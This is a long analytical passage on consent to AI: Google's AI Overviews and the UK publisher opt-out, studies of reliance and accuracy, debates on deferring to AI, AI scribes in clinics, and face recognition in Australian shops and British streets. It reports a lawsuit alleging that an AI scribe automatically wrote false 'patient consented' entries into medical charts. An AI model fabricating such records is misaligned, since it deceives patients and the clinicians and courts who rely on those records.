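TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* takes its title from Google's explanation. The explanation is fair for ranking, since AI models help decide which links come first. But most objectors only want a results page without the written answer, which Google's own filter and the filter in Los Angeles both produce. Google also first offered AI Overviews as an opt-in experiment, according to its answers in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*.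 Google could therefore offer a lasting switch if it wanted to.

### What publishers can refuse

Website owners now have a right that searchers lack. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and imposed its first rules under that regime on 3 June 2026. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers, defined as anyone who makes content available on the web, stop Google from using their pages to train its generative AI or for "grounding", which means composing and checking answers against web pages. Google may not move publishers' links down the ordinary results in retaliation.

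Google had until 3 December to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British website owners on the day of the decision and plans to offer the controls worldwide.

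The right to opt out does not require Google to remove material it has already used to train its models. Some publishers asked for an opt-in, because they had let Google copy their pages to show links to them, and AI answers go beyond that purpose. This is Pistilli and Trevelin's scope problem, applied to newspapers instead of a voice actor. The CMA kept the opt-out and left copyright to the government.

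Opting out can also hurt a publisher. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the Overview from its rivals' articles. The newspaper then loses its link in the Overview but doesn't win back the readers who stop there. Several respondents told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out for such reasons, and the CMA promised to monitor the effects and consider rules on fair payment if necessary. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, adds that publishers who sign new deals with Google give up the option.

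### Why searchers got no equivalent

The CMA set out to protect publishers and expected consumers to benefit indirectly, from a healthier supply of web content, clearer links to sources and more competition among AI services. Publishers could show a loss of traffic and income, and they own material that Google needs. A searcher, by contrast, loses a few seconds or some peace of mind, and her leaving has little effect on Google.

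No deeper principle seems to explain the difference. One power the CMA relied on lets it stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI alongside its traditional search engine. A searcher who wants links and gets an AI answer as well has much the same complaint. Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, not a collection of separable features, but the CMA still required it to separate publishers' content from the AI features.

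The publishers' opt-out could even make matters worse for searchers. If careful publishers withdraw and careless ones stay, Google will write its answers from poorer material, but the answers will appear in the same place and be worded just as confidently.

### What people do when an answer appears

The best evidence on behaviour comes from the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). Pew analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of those without, according to the Taiwanese news report *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026). They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of the pages that had one. Pew also found that people ended their browsing session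 after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

Pew did not randomly assign which searches showed a summary. Google showed summaries more often for long queries and for questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a one-sentence answer, so part of the gap would probably exist without AI. The 1% figure is less affected by this problem because it doesn't compare different kinds of search. Google also objected that the searches were not representative.

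People can leave AI summaries in search unchecked without trusting them much. In a Pew survey from August 2025, about half of the Americans who had come across these summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

Not checking an AI answer is often sensible, as is not reading a privacy policy. At McDonald and Cranor's value of $4.48 for an hour of leisure, two minutes of checking costs about 15 cents. If one answer in ten is wrong and checking always catches the error, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $1.50. Most people lose nothing if they get a film's release year wrong, but a wrong dose of medicine could seriously harm them. Pew's figure combines both kinds of search, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour is over-reliance, meaning that people accept answers they had good reason to check.

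In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research consumer products with either a conventional search engine or a tool built on a language model. The people with the AI tool finished faster and did about as well on routine tasks, but they tended to repeat the model's mistakes. Colour-coding the model's statements by how likely they were to be right helped people notice errors. The participants knew they were using an AI tool for a task, so the study does not show how people treat an AI answer they never requested.

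### How accurate the answers are

There is no good single figure for the accuracy of AI Overviews, partly because Google keeps changing the models behind them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), by Desheng Hu and colleagues, examined 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. A featured snippet is an older Google feature that quotes one web page above the other links. When a results page showed both an Overview and a snippet, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the snippets included medical safeguards, such as advice to see a professional. Inconsistency doesn't show which answer was wrong, but a parent who read only the first answer would not know that the two conflicted.

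Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses technology for children, ran more than 2,600 tests of AI Overviews and AI Mode. PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children* reports that the group found incorrect and inconsistent answers. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that the features also completed all 180 homework assignments in the tests and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk. Google replied that it could not replicate many of the results and that it got better answers in its own tests. The group was looking for dangers to children, so its results do not give an error rate for ordinary searches.

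### When to defer to an AI system

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of how much a person should defer to an AI system if it were more reliable than she is. On the pre-emption view, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human experts, an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons for believing something. On the total evidence view, an authority's word is a strong reason that she should weigh alongside her other reasons.

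The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. If a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field and a searcher is right on 60%, with independent errors, the system will be right and the searcher wrong on 36% of questions (0.9 × 0.4). The reverse will happen on 6% (0.1 × 0.6), so when they disagree, the odds are six to one in the system's favour. If she always defers to the system, she will be right 90% of the time. Following her own opinion in half of the disagreements lowers that to 75%, so adding her own judgement seems only to make her less accurate.

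Lange grants that this argument is attractive but thinks AI strengthens the standard objections to pre-emption. An authority may not have considered something that the person deferring to it knows, and a system's impressive record makes people assume that it has. People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and an AI system gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that might lead them to doubt a human expert. Finally, someone who replaces her own reasons with a bare verdict has nothing left with which to understand or question it. This last objection is weaker against AI Overviews than against systems that return only a score, because Overviews link to their sources, though the links help only people who open them.

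On Lange's own account, a person should defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

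This rule is closer to pre-emption than Lange's description suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, she defers and sets her own reasons aside. A defender of pre-emption could accept most of the list as a guide to when an authority's word stops being authoritative. The more important disagreement is over the fourth condition. The 90% in the calculation is an average over many questions, and the system may do much worse on those where she knows something it doesn't. Her judgement can then improve the result, because she overrides the system on those questions rather than at random.

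### A search about a father's diet

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a Google AI Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Specialists considered this the opposite of what patients needed, the newspaper reported, because people with this cancer often struggle to keep up their weight for treatment.

Suppose the hospital's dietitian has already told the family to choose high-calorie meals. If the daughter lets the Overview pre-empt her own reasons, she sets aside both the dietitian's advice and her father's weight loss. Under Lange's third condition, she should hold back from deferring to the Overview because the dietitian disagrees with it. She should also hold back under the fourth, because her search didn't mention his weight loss. She should ring the dietitian before changing his meals.

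A defender of pre-emption would probably agree and add that the dietitian was the authority. The two views conflict only if the Overview deserves to count as an authority, and Lange thinks few current AI systems do. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when it may be wrong. A narrow program for reading scans may come close, but an Overview covers subjects as different as tumours and cinema times, so there is no single field in which anyone could have validated it.

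Suppose the family has not yet seen a dietitian. The third condition no longer helps, because the daughter may not know that weight loss matters. She would have to rely on the first two, which means knowing how Google tests its medical answers and how often they fail. Lange's test therefore works best for people who already know a good deal. Those who most need an answer have the least to check it against, though they may also gain the most from a good one. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that AI advice can help people who cannot reach or afford a professional. For them, the advice should be compared with what they would otherwise have found, which may be a worse website.

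### From use to acceptance

Google's 2.5 billion figure counts use, and because an Overview appears without a request, the figure may well include people who scrolled past the answer. Those who read it did not necessarily act on it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI system's output in a consequential decision with little checking or thought of their own. They find that most studies measure willingness or self-reported use, so nobody yet knows how common delegation is.

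Acting on an answer still doesn't show that the person judged its source reliable. The daughter may follow the Overview because she is tired, it is late and the paragraph is there. Lange's definition of an authority, taken from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, requires her to believe, correctly, that the source is better placed than she is and able to help her. Someone can read the first thing on the page without having any belief about that. If the advice harms her father, Google cannot treat the fact that she read it as evidence that she had accepted the risk.

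Someone who has used Overviews for a year and found them dependable has better grounds for trust, and her continued use does express a judgement. But she can learn only from the mistakes she discovers, and she may be least likely to discover mistakes in the most important answers. She will find out about a wrong cinema time when she arrives at the cinema, but she may never find out that advice about a sick man's diet was bad, because his illness would also explain why he got weaker.

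Google could reply that people have always relied on search results they did not choose, since nobody agreed to its ranking formula and most people never look beyond the first page. Experimental evidence supports this reply. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reordered Google's results for a small group of students and tracked their eyes. The students still favoured the top links, even when those links were less relevant. Featured snippets later put an answer above the list, long before AI Overviews.

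People's beliefs were influenced without their asking long before AI Overviews, which extend that influence but also change what a searcher can do about it. A list of results offers her several pages by different authors, and she has to pick one. If a cancer charity and a vitamin shop disagree, she can see both names and guess which to trust. An Overview may merge them into one paragraph that omits the disagreement, so she has to open the sources to find it. Google also writes that paragraph, whereas a misleading page in a list has its own author, whom she can hold to account. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make a similar comparison with doctors and lawyers, whose advice people can question and who answer for their mistakes.

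The reply also fails to show that people accept AI answers now. If they never accepted the ranking and just used what came first, their long reliance on it is not evidence that they accept the answers. Google could get better evidence by hiding each AI Overview behind a button marked "Show AI answer". Opening one would take a second, and nobody would face another consent request. Pressing the button would show that a searcher wanted to read the answer, but not that she believed it.

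## AI note-takers in the doctor's office

Many doctors ask patients before switching on an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, whereas Google shows searchers AI answers without asking. Few other uses of AI are so well suited to individual consent. The patient gets one request, about one tool, from a person she can question, so a failure of consent can't be blamed on dark patterns or fatigue from repeated consent banners. She can usually refuse and still see the doctor, who then types the note. The doctor also has a professional duty to put her interests first, the kind of fiduciary duty that some legal scholars want to impose on AI companies.

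### From the microphone to the medical record

*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed against two Californian health systems, describes how one AI note-taker works. The clinician starts an app on a phone or tablet in the consulting room, and the app records everything she and the patient say. It sends the audio to outside servers associated with its maker, Abridge, where software transcribes the speech and AI models turn the transcript into a structured draft note. The clinician then corrects the draft and files it in the patient's electronic health record.

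Corrections to a scribe's draft matter because the draft can misrepresent the visit. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 family doctors in and around Toronto who had used various scribes. One doctor's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it as the main diagnosis. Another doctor discussed weight loss and nutrition with a woman who had metastatic cancer, but the note omitted the cancer because neither of them had needed to say it aloud. When a man remarked that his wife's leg hurt, the scribe recorded her leg pain in his note.

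The doctor is the user of the AI scribe. The patient and any relatives she mentions, such as a wife with a sore leg, are affected people, although the patient may benefit too. She can agree to a recording of her own voice, but she can't agree on her relatives' behalf.

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from health care organisations and found that clinicians most often ask for consent aloud during the visit, with written forms the next most common method. The companies that make AI note-takers mostly leave consent to the hospital.

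### What patients agree to when they know more

Lawrence and colleagues studied these requests at NYU Langone Health, a large academic medical centre in New York. Between March and December 2024 they wrote to 34 clinicians who had tried a scribe in a pilot, and 18 agreed to be observed at work and interviewed. To protect privacy, they recruited patients separately, through a commercial research app. They found 103 NYU Langone patients who said a doctor had used such a tool with them, and paid each $30 to complete an hour-long survey.

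About three quarters of the 103 patients (77) said they were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe. When they had only basic information about it, 84 (81.6%) consented. When the description added details about the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, the number consenting fell by about a third, to 57 (55.3%).

These figures appear to be survey answers to sample wording, not decisions patients made with a doctor waiting. Most respondents were college graduates, and all spoke English. If they read the short version first, the long one may have alarmed them partly because it showed that the short one had left things out. The longer wording also added several facts at once, so we can't tell which ones caused the change. We can be more confident that the longer wording put people off than about how large the effect was.

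Another pair of answers suggests that the company's role was important. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. Since 84 agreed to the short version, at least

84 + 61 − 103 = 42

patients must have given both answers. They accepted the scribe while objecting to something that scribes of this kind can't work without, because the audio has to reach the vendor before anyone gets a note. Some of them may have taken "sharing" to mean keeping the recording or using it for other purposes. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 patients gave both answers even with the longer description.

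Even the modest standard in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires a patient to know what she is being asked to consent to. Letting a doctor record her is different from letting a company receive the recording, and many of the New York patients evidently cared about the difference. A doctor who asks only "Is it all right if I use an AI tool to take notes?" has not asked whether a company may receive the recording.

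Patients' answers also depended on the subject of the visit. In a routine physical examination, 63% said the scribe would not change how they behaved, but 35% said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 51% when discussing illicit activity. Patients were also more comfortable with AI writing routine notes (63%) than helping to make a diagnosis (30%). A single yes at registration would not record these differences, so Lawrence and colleagues suggest that clinics might let patients accept the scribe for some kinds of visit and not others.

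### Fewer than one refusal in 200

Patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, have refused scribes far less often. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of scribes in its Californian clinics, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused. In the New York survey, 18% declined even the short version.

Part of the gap is probably the usual difference between what people say and what they do. Many more Germans said they customised their cookie choices than seem to open the settings, and it is just as easy to say in a survey that you would refuse a scribe. But that doesn't explain why so few patients refuse one in the clinic.

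Trust may explain much of it. Several of the New York patients said they trusted their doctor, and one assumed the hospital's lawyers and privacy specialists had already approved the tool. Such trust can be a good reason to agree, since patients also rely on a surgeon's choice of instruments without asking to inspect them.

Minimal notice would produce the same figure. Kaiser's standard procedure could be a spoken explanation or a sign. A patient who doesn't read the sign will not refuse, but under Simmons's conditions her silence isn't consent, because she doesn't know she is being asked for an answer.

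Patients may also say yes out of deference to the doctor rather than to the AI system. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one New York physician asked. Some patients wanted the front desk to ask instead, so they would feel less pressure. Simmons would still count a yes given with mild awkwardness, since the board members in his example could consent while nervous of their chairman. But a patient who depends on the doctor for a prescription or a referral may feel more than mild awkwardness.

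Doctors may overestimate how much their recommendation affects patients' consent. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. If their clinician recommended the scribe, 34.5% said they would be more likely to consent, 11% said less likely, and 53% said it would make no difference. The sample was small, and people are not always good at predicting how they will respond to pressure.

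Doctors can also lower the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some of the New York clinicians used a "gut feeling" to judge which patients would dislike the scribe, and didn't use it with them. Patients who would have refused are then not counted as refusals. It is unclear whether this happened at Kaiser, but it could happen wherever doctors decide when to use the tool.

A health system could find out the main reason patients agree by varying the wording of the request and who makes it. If patients agree because they trust the clinic, refusals should stay rare even after the clinic fully explains the vendor's role, but if they agree because they were told too little, that explanation should increase refusals. If patients agree because they find it hard to refuse a doctor, refusals should rise when a receptionist asks or when the request comes in a message before the visit. The New York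 results suggest that too little information is the main reason, but nobody has yet confirmed them with real decisions in a clinic.

### Questions that doctors could not answer

The Toronto doctors' accounts show how hard it can be to give a good explanation. Huang and colleagues interviewed all 17 doctors, followed five of them through their appointments in late 2024, and had the other twelve demonstrate how they used their scribes. Most of the findings come from the interviews, so patients' views appear mainly as their doctors remembered them.

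Fifteen of the doctors said that introducing the scribe and getting consent added to the demands of a visit. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, estimated that explaining it to a new patient took two to five minutes of a ten-to-fifteen-minute appointment. Patients with mental or sexual health concerns had asked this doctor where the data went and who could see it, and the doctor didn't feel able to answer fully. A few clinics had endorsed particular products and trained their doctors on them. Most of the doctors had tried out products without such training, and their knowledge of how the products worked varied.

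Clinicians in New York were often unsure too. One doctor asked where the recordings went and was uncomfortable to learn that the product team would store them for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology.

This weakens the comparison with a surgeon's instruments. Patients can reasonably let a surgeon choose the scalpel because surgeons know about scalpels, but a family doctor may know little more than the patient about a software company's servers. The patient is trusting whoever negotiated the contract, usually someone at the hospital whom she will never meet. That trust may be well placed, but the hospital should then give its doctors answers to patients' questions.

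One patient agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a very sensitive matter recorded, even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient wanted only his doctor to form an opinion and write the note. Withdrawing consent is much easier here than withdrawing a voice from a trained model, since the doctor can stop the recording at once. But the vendor may already have the earlier part of the recording, so it should delete that part when the doctor turns the scribe off.

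One doctor said that in very sensitive appointments with patients new to the scribe, "I usually just don't bring it up", to avoid adding to their stress. Huang and colleagues describe this as a decision not to introduce the tool. The doctor seems to have left the scribe off and taken notes as before, in which case the patients had nothing to consent to.

Ten of the 17 doctors said that scribes helped them listen and engage with patients, and one said that mental health patients felt "more heard" when nobody was typing. The patients most likely to hold back in front of a scribe may therefore also be among those who would benefit most from one. A doctor who guesses their preference instead of asking spares them a difficult question, but also takes away a choice some of them would have wanted.

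### One-party and all-party recording laws

American law doesn't always require doctors to ask patients before recording them. Under the federal Wiretap Act and the laws of most states, one participant in a conversation, such as the doctor, may record it without telling the others. Lawyers call this one-party consent. New York follows this rule, so NYU Langone's policy of asking every patient goes further than the state's recording law requires. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require all parties to agree before anyone records a private conversation.

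All-party laws help the patient more, but they don't guarantee informed consent. Courts can infer agreement when someone keeps talking after a clear warning that they are being recorded. A patient could therefore consent under the recording law by staying in the room, without learning anything about the vendor. Medical confidentiality laws may require more before a hospital sends identifiable information to an outside company.

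Patients in California have relied on both kinds of law. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in state court in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* calls it one of the first known cases of its kind. According to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Saucedo alleges that Sharp used Abridge to record his July appointment without telling him, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes. He says that when he complained, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him it could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

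His most troubling allegation is that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", when nobody had asked them. Sharp has declined to comment on the case.

If this is true, the charts can't be used as evidence of consent. Faden and Beauchamp worried that a signed form might not reflect a real decision, but signing at least requires the patient to act. Software that writes "the patient consented" by default can produce a perfect record without the patient doing anything. A hospital that calculated its refusal rate from such charts would count Saucedo among the people who agreed.

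According to the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation per patient would total more than $500 million. Saucedo also wants the court to order corrections to patients' records and stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent.

On 8 April 2026, three other patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems, in federal court. They say they received no clear notice that an AI system would record their appointments and send the audio outside the clinic. Their law firm, Potter Handy, relies on the state's recording and medical confidentiality laws and on the federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim looks harder to win because the doctors' agreement to the recording would normally be enough under that act. To overcome that, the patients would have to show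 that someone made the recordings in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

These patients can point to a particular appointment, and Saucedo can also point to a note from it. That gives them an advantage over the Gmail users, who could not identify anything Gemini had read. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in either case, so the allegations remain unproven.

More cases have followed. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a new suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports that patients' lawyers in Ohio have sued Dayton Children's Hospital for allegedly letting Abridge take recordings away and use them to improve its products. That alleged use would be a problem even if every family had agreed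 to the scribe, because permission to write a child's medical note does not cover product development.

A patient who doubts the consent entry in her chart may want to hear the recording. In August 2026 a Washington trial judge ruled that Gail Raphael had no right to the scribe's recording of a video appointment that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. State law gives patients access to their health information but exempts material that a clinic holds solely for "administrative purposes", and the judge decided that helping a doctor write a note was such a purpose.

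*Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (Henry) reports the ruling for the American Medical Association (AMA), which supported the clinic's side. The AMA compared the recording to dictation or a doctor's rough notes. The comparison works well for the draft, which has no authority until the doctor approves it, but less well for the audio. Rough notes contain what a doctor chose to write down, while a recording contains everything the patient said and might settle whether anyone asked her permission. The decision concerns one state's records law and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but if other courts follow it, patients may have to sue to hear the recording, which is the best evidence of whether they consented.

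### The cost of asking

Some doctors think that asking for consent does more harm than good. One told Lawrence and colleagues that every second of a visit counts, and that asking for consent and explaining the tool was "a waste of time". Another had noticed that being asked made some patients suspicious. If a scribe lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a keyboard, five minutes spent discussing it could use up much of the benefit. On this view, clinics are putting patients through a formality that most of them never wanted.

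Surveys support only a small part of that claim. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports on a national survey of US adults from November 2025. For AI that takes clinical notes, 46% wanted the clinic to ask permission each time, 38% wanted notice but did not need to give permission, and 16% wanted neither. A narrow majority therefore did not need to be asked each time, but 84% wanted at least to be told. Answers were similar for AI that helps with diagnosis or treatment, where 54% wanted to give permission each time.

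The Michigan questions had no suitable option for people who want to be asked once and not again. Kathiramalai and colleagues offered that option in England, and only 11% of their respondents chose it, while 65% wanted to be asked at every visit or every use. Nearly a quarter said they would rather not be told when a clinician used a scribe. Some patients do dislike being asked, as some doctors find, but these patients seem to be a minority.

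Clinics can also move most of the explanation out of the appointment. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed 1,893 patients of UC Davis Health in California before the health system introduced an AI scribe. Of these patients, 48% had a favourable view of how it would affect a visit, 33% were neutral and 19% had an unfavourable view. The most popular time to be told about it was when making the appointment (43%), compared with 32% for on arrival in the examination room. The respondents were older and more often white than the clinics' patients as a whole. The description they read did not mention an outside company, so their views may be favourable partly because they were told so little.

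Sending a form in advance is not enough, because people may agree without reading it, as they do with cookie banners. Lawrence and colleagues recommend an explanation before the visit and a short confirmation in the room, separate from the general consent to treatment. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, also wants doctors to ask for consent separately and patients to be able to withdraw it later. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026).

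Medicine no longer accepts telling patients less about a treatment so that they won't refuse it, even though a frightened patient may refuse something that would save her life. The case for telling patients less about an AI scribe is much weaker, because a patient who refuses one usually gets the same appointment with more typing. A doctor might still think it kinder to say less if a full explanation would lead, for example, a quarter of patients to refuse a tool that would have improved their care, but that is the same reasoning medicine gave up for treatments.

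That depends on clinics continuing to offer appointments without a scribe. If they come to use the time scribes save to book more patients each day, patients who refuse could face a rushed visit or a longer wait. Going elsewhere might not help, since HIPAA Journal lists Johns Hopkins, the Mayo Clinic and Mount Sinai among the many large providers that use Abridge, which is only one of the available scribes. Clinics should protect the option of typed notes now, while that is still easy.

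Hospitals can also reduce what they need to explain by limiting what vendors may do with recordings. In the English survey, 42% of people said assurance about data protection would make them more comfortable, the most common choice, compared with 18% for a clear consent process. If a hospital's contract forbids the vendor to keep recordings or use them to improve its products, a doctor can truthfully say in about ten seconds that a company will receive the audio, draft the note and then delete the recording. A hospital that lets the vendor do more will need longer to explain it, and has less reason to object to the time consent takes.

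## Face recognition in shops, streets and airports

A doctor can ask a patient before turning on an AI scribe, but a shop with a face recognition camera over its door can't ask customers before scanning them, because it has to scan them to find out whether they are people it is looking for. Nearly everyone it scans is not, and they get no prompt to accept or decline.

### How a camera picks out a listed face

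Software finds a face in the camera's picture, and a neural network converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people don't. The software then compares the new template with those on a watchlist. If *x* is the passer-by's template and *y* is the closest one on the list, the system raises an alert when

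similarity(*x*, *y*) ≥ *t*.

The operator chooses the threshold *t*. Lowering it catches more of the people on the list but also stops more people who merely resemble them.

A face recognition system has to make a template of every passer-by before it can compare anyone with its watchlist. A register of people who object wouldn't help, because the system would have to store their templates and scan their faces to identify them. An entrance without scanning would respect refusals, but people on the watchlist would use it too. Deleting templates quickly limits later misuse, but it doesn't prevent the initial scan.

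### The Bunnings case

Between November 2018 and November 2021, Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, scanned the face of every person who entered any of 63 stores and compared it with a list of people the company linked to past crime or violence. The practice became widely known in 2022, after the consumer group CHOICE asked 25 retailers whether they used face recognition.

Bunnings stores had signs, but the company acknowledged that the early ones didn't mention face recognition, according to MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*. A later version, quoted in Dowdle's *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*, warned of "video surveillance, which may include facial recognition".

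The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), investigated Bunnings. Australian law treats face templates as sensitive information, which an organisation generally needs consent to collect. In November 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had not obtained consent, had not properly told customers about the system and could not rely on any exception. In the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she called the system "the most intrusive option" and said it had probably captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people.

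Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to overturn the finding. It argued, among other things, that it held a customer's data for only four milliseconds and so had not collected it. The tribunal rejected that argument on 4 February 2026, and it upheld the findings about poor notice. But it decided that Bunnings had been entitled to scan customers without their consent. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for retailers, explains that the tribunal considered three matters:

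- **Suitability.** Alerts let staff remove known offenders before anything happened, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft. Staff checked each match themselves.
- **Alternatives.** Bunnings stores are large, have several entrances and sell axes and drills. No other security measure could pick out repeat offenders in the same way.
- **Proportionality.** Staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days, while the system deleted unmatched templates almost at once.

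Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told other retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

Bunnings relied partly on an exception for serious threats to safety, which applies only where asking for consent is unreasonable or impracticable. Everyone in the case agreed that asking every customer was impracticable. A technology that makes asking impracticable therefore meets one of the legal conditions for using it without consent, and customers are protected only by the remaining condition, that the shop reasonably believes the scanning is necessary. That condition can still stop a retailer. Kmart scanned everyone who entered 28 of its stores, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*, and in August 2025 Kind found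 this disproportionate. The tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027.

### Whether a sign at the door can create consent

The OAIC's guide says a sign will not generally be enough, because walking past one is unlikely to meet all the conditions of valid consent. But the law firm Holding Redlich suggests, based on its reading of the Bunnings decision, that Bunnings might have been able to infer consent from customers' decision to come in if the notices had been adequate.

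The law firm's position has some support in philosophy. In Raz's example, a park visitor takes on a duty just by walking in past a notice. Suppose a customer in a hardware shop's car park reads a large sign saying "We scan every face that enters this shop". Another hardware shop is five minutes away, but she decides that she doesn't mind being scanned. She knows what her entry will permit and could easily turn back, so it is hard to say what her consent lacks.

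A sign can't secure consent from people who don't read it, such as a customer who walks in talking to her children, and the camera can't distinguish her from a customer who has read it. The Bunnings wording would have failed even with careful readers, because "may include" doesn't tell them whether the shop scans faces. According to the guide, consent is easier to get in places that deal with people before they arrive, such as a club that can ask when someone applies for membership.

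Signs also do less to establish consent as more shops put them up. *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (Hawkesbury Gazette, 2026) reports that Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains, have been trying face recognition. People can't put off buying food for long, as they can with a drill, so in a town where both supermarkets scan faces, reading the sign gives a shopper no useful choice. Under Simmons's conditions, the shopper's entry would no longer count as consent, even though she knows more than the Bunnings customers did.

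Signs are still worth requiring. They let people complain, help journalists and regulators see where to investigate, and may deter thieves. These benefits don't depend on treating entry as consent.

### Safety in shops

In December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring face recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. According to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026), the company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. Staff who face this behaviour also have a claim to protection, since they can't choose their customers, while a customer who dislikes cameras can often shop elsewhere.

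Bunnings already scans faces in all its New Zealand stores, and Bunnings (2026) says that 69% of staff there think the system has improved safety. This is weak evidence, since Bunnings commissioned the survey and it covered 150 employees. In April, Bunnings (2026) also reported that threatening incidents in these stores had risen from 303 to 697 in four years, with repeat offenders responsible for 34%. Even a perfect watchlist could not have flagged whoever caused the rest, because it would have had no earlier record of them.

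A 2024 trial in New Zealand supermarkets provides better evidence. The Foodstuffs North Island chain used face recognition in 25 stores and compared them with stores that didn't have it. Evaluators estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner examined the trial and reported in June 2025 that the cameras had made about 226 million scans, many of the same people. Staff received 1,742 alerts and confirmed 1,208 as matches, about one for every 187,000 scans.

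Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a scan is for someone who doesn't match. If it is no worse than a glance from a guard, a 16% reduction easily justifies it. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia told Information Age that the system treats every customer as a suspect. He also said that ordinary security cameras do effectively the same job. That is less convincing, because the tribunal found that nothing else could identify repeat offenders in this way. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, another campaign group, raised a harder problem: a shop could later use the cameras to monitor its employees, down to their toilet breaks. More accurate software would make that easier. A binding limit on the cameras' purpose would address the problem, but customers and staff can't secure one by entering the shop.

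The proportion of Australians who consider face recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to a survey in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

### Police cameras in British streets

British police scan faces in the street under their general power to prevent and detect crime, and don't claim that pedestrians consent. Data protection law lets them process biometric data without consent where this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. Asking for consent would defeat the purpose, since a man wanted for kidnapping would refuse. Inferring consent from someone's presence in the street would require something like Locke's view that anyone who travels a country's roads has tacitly accepted its government.

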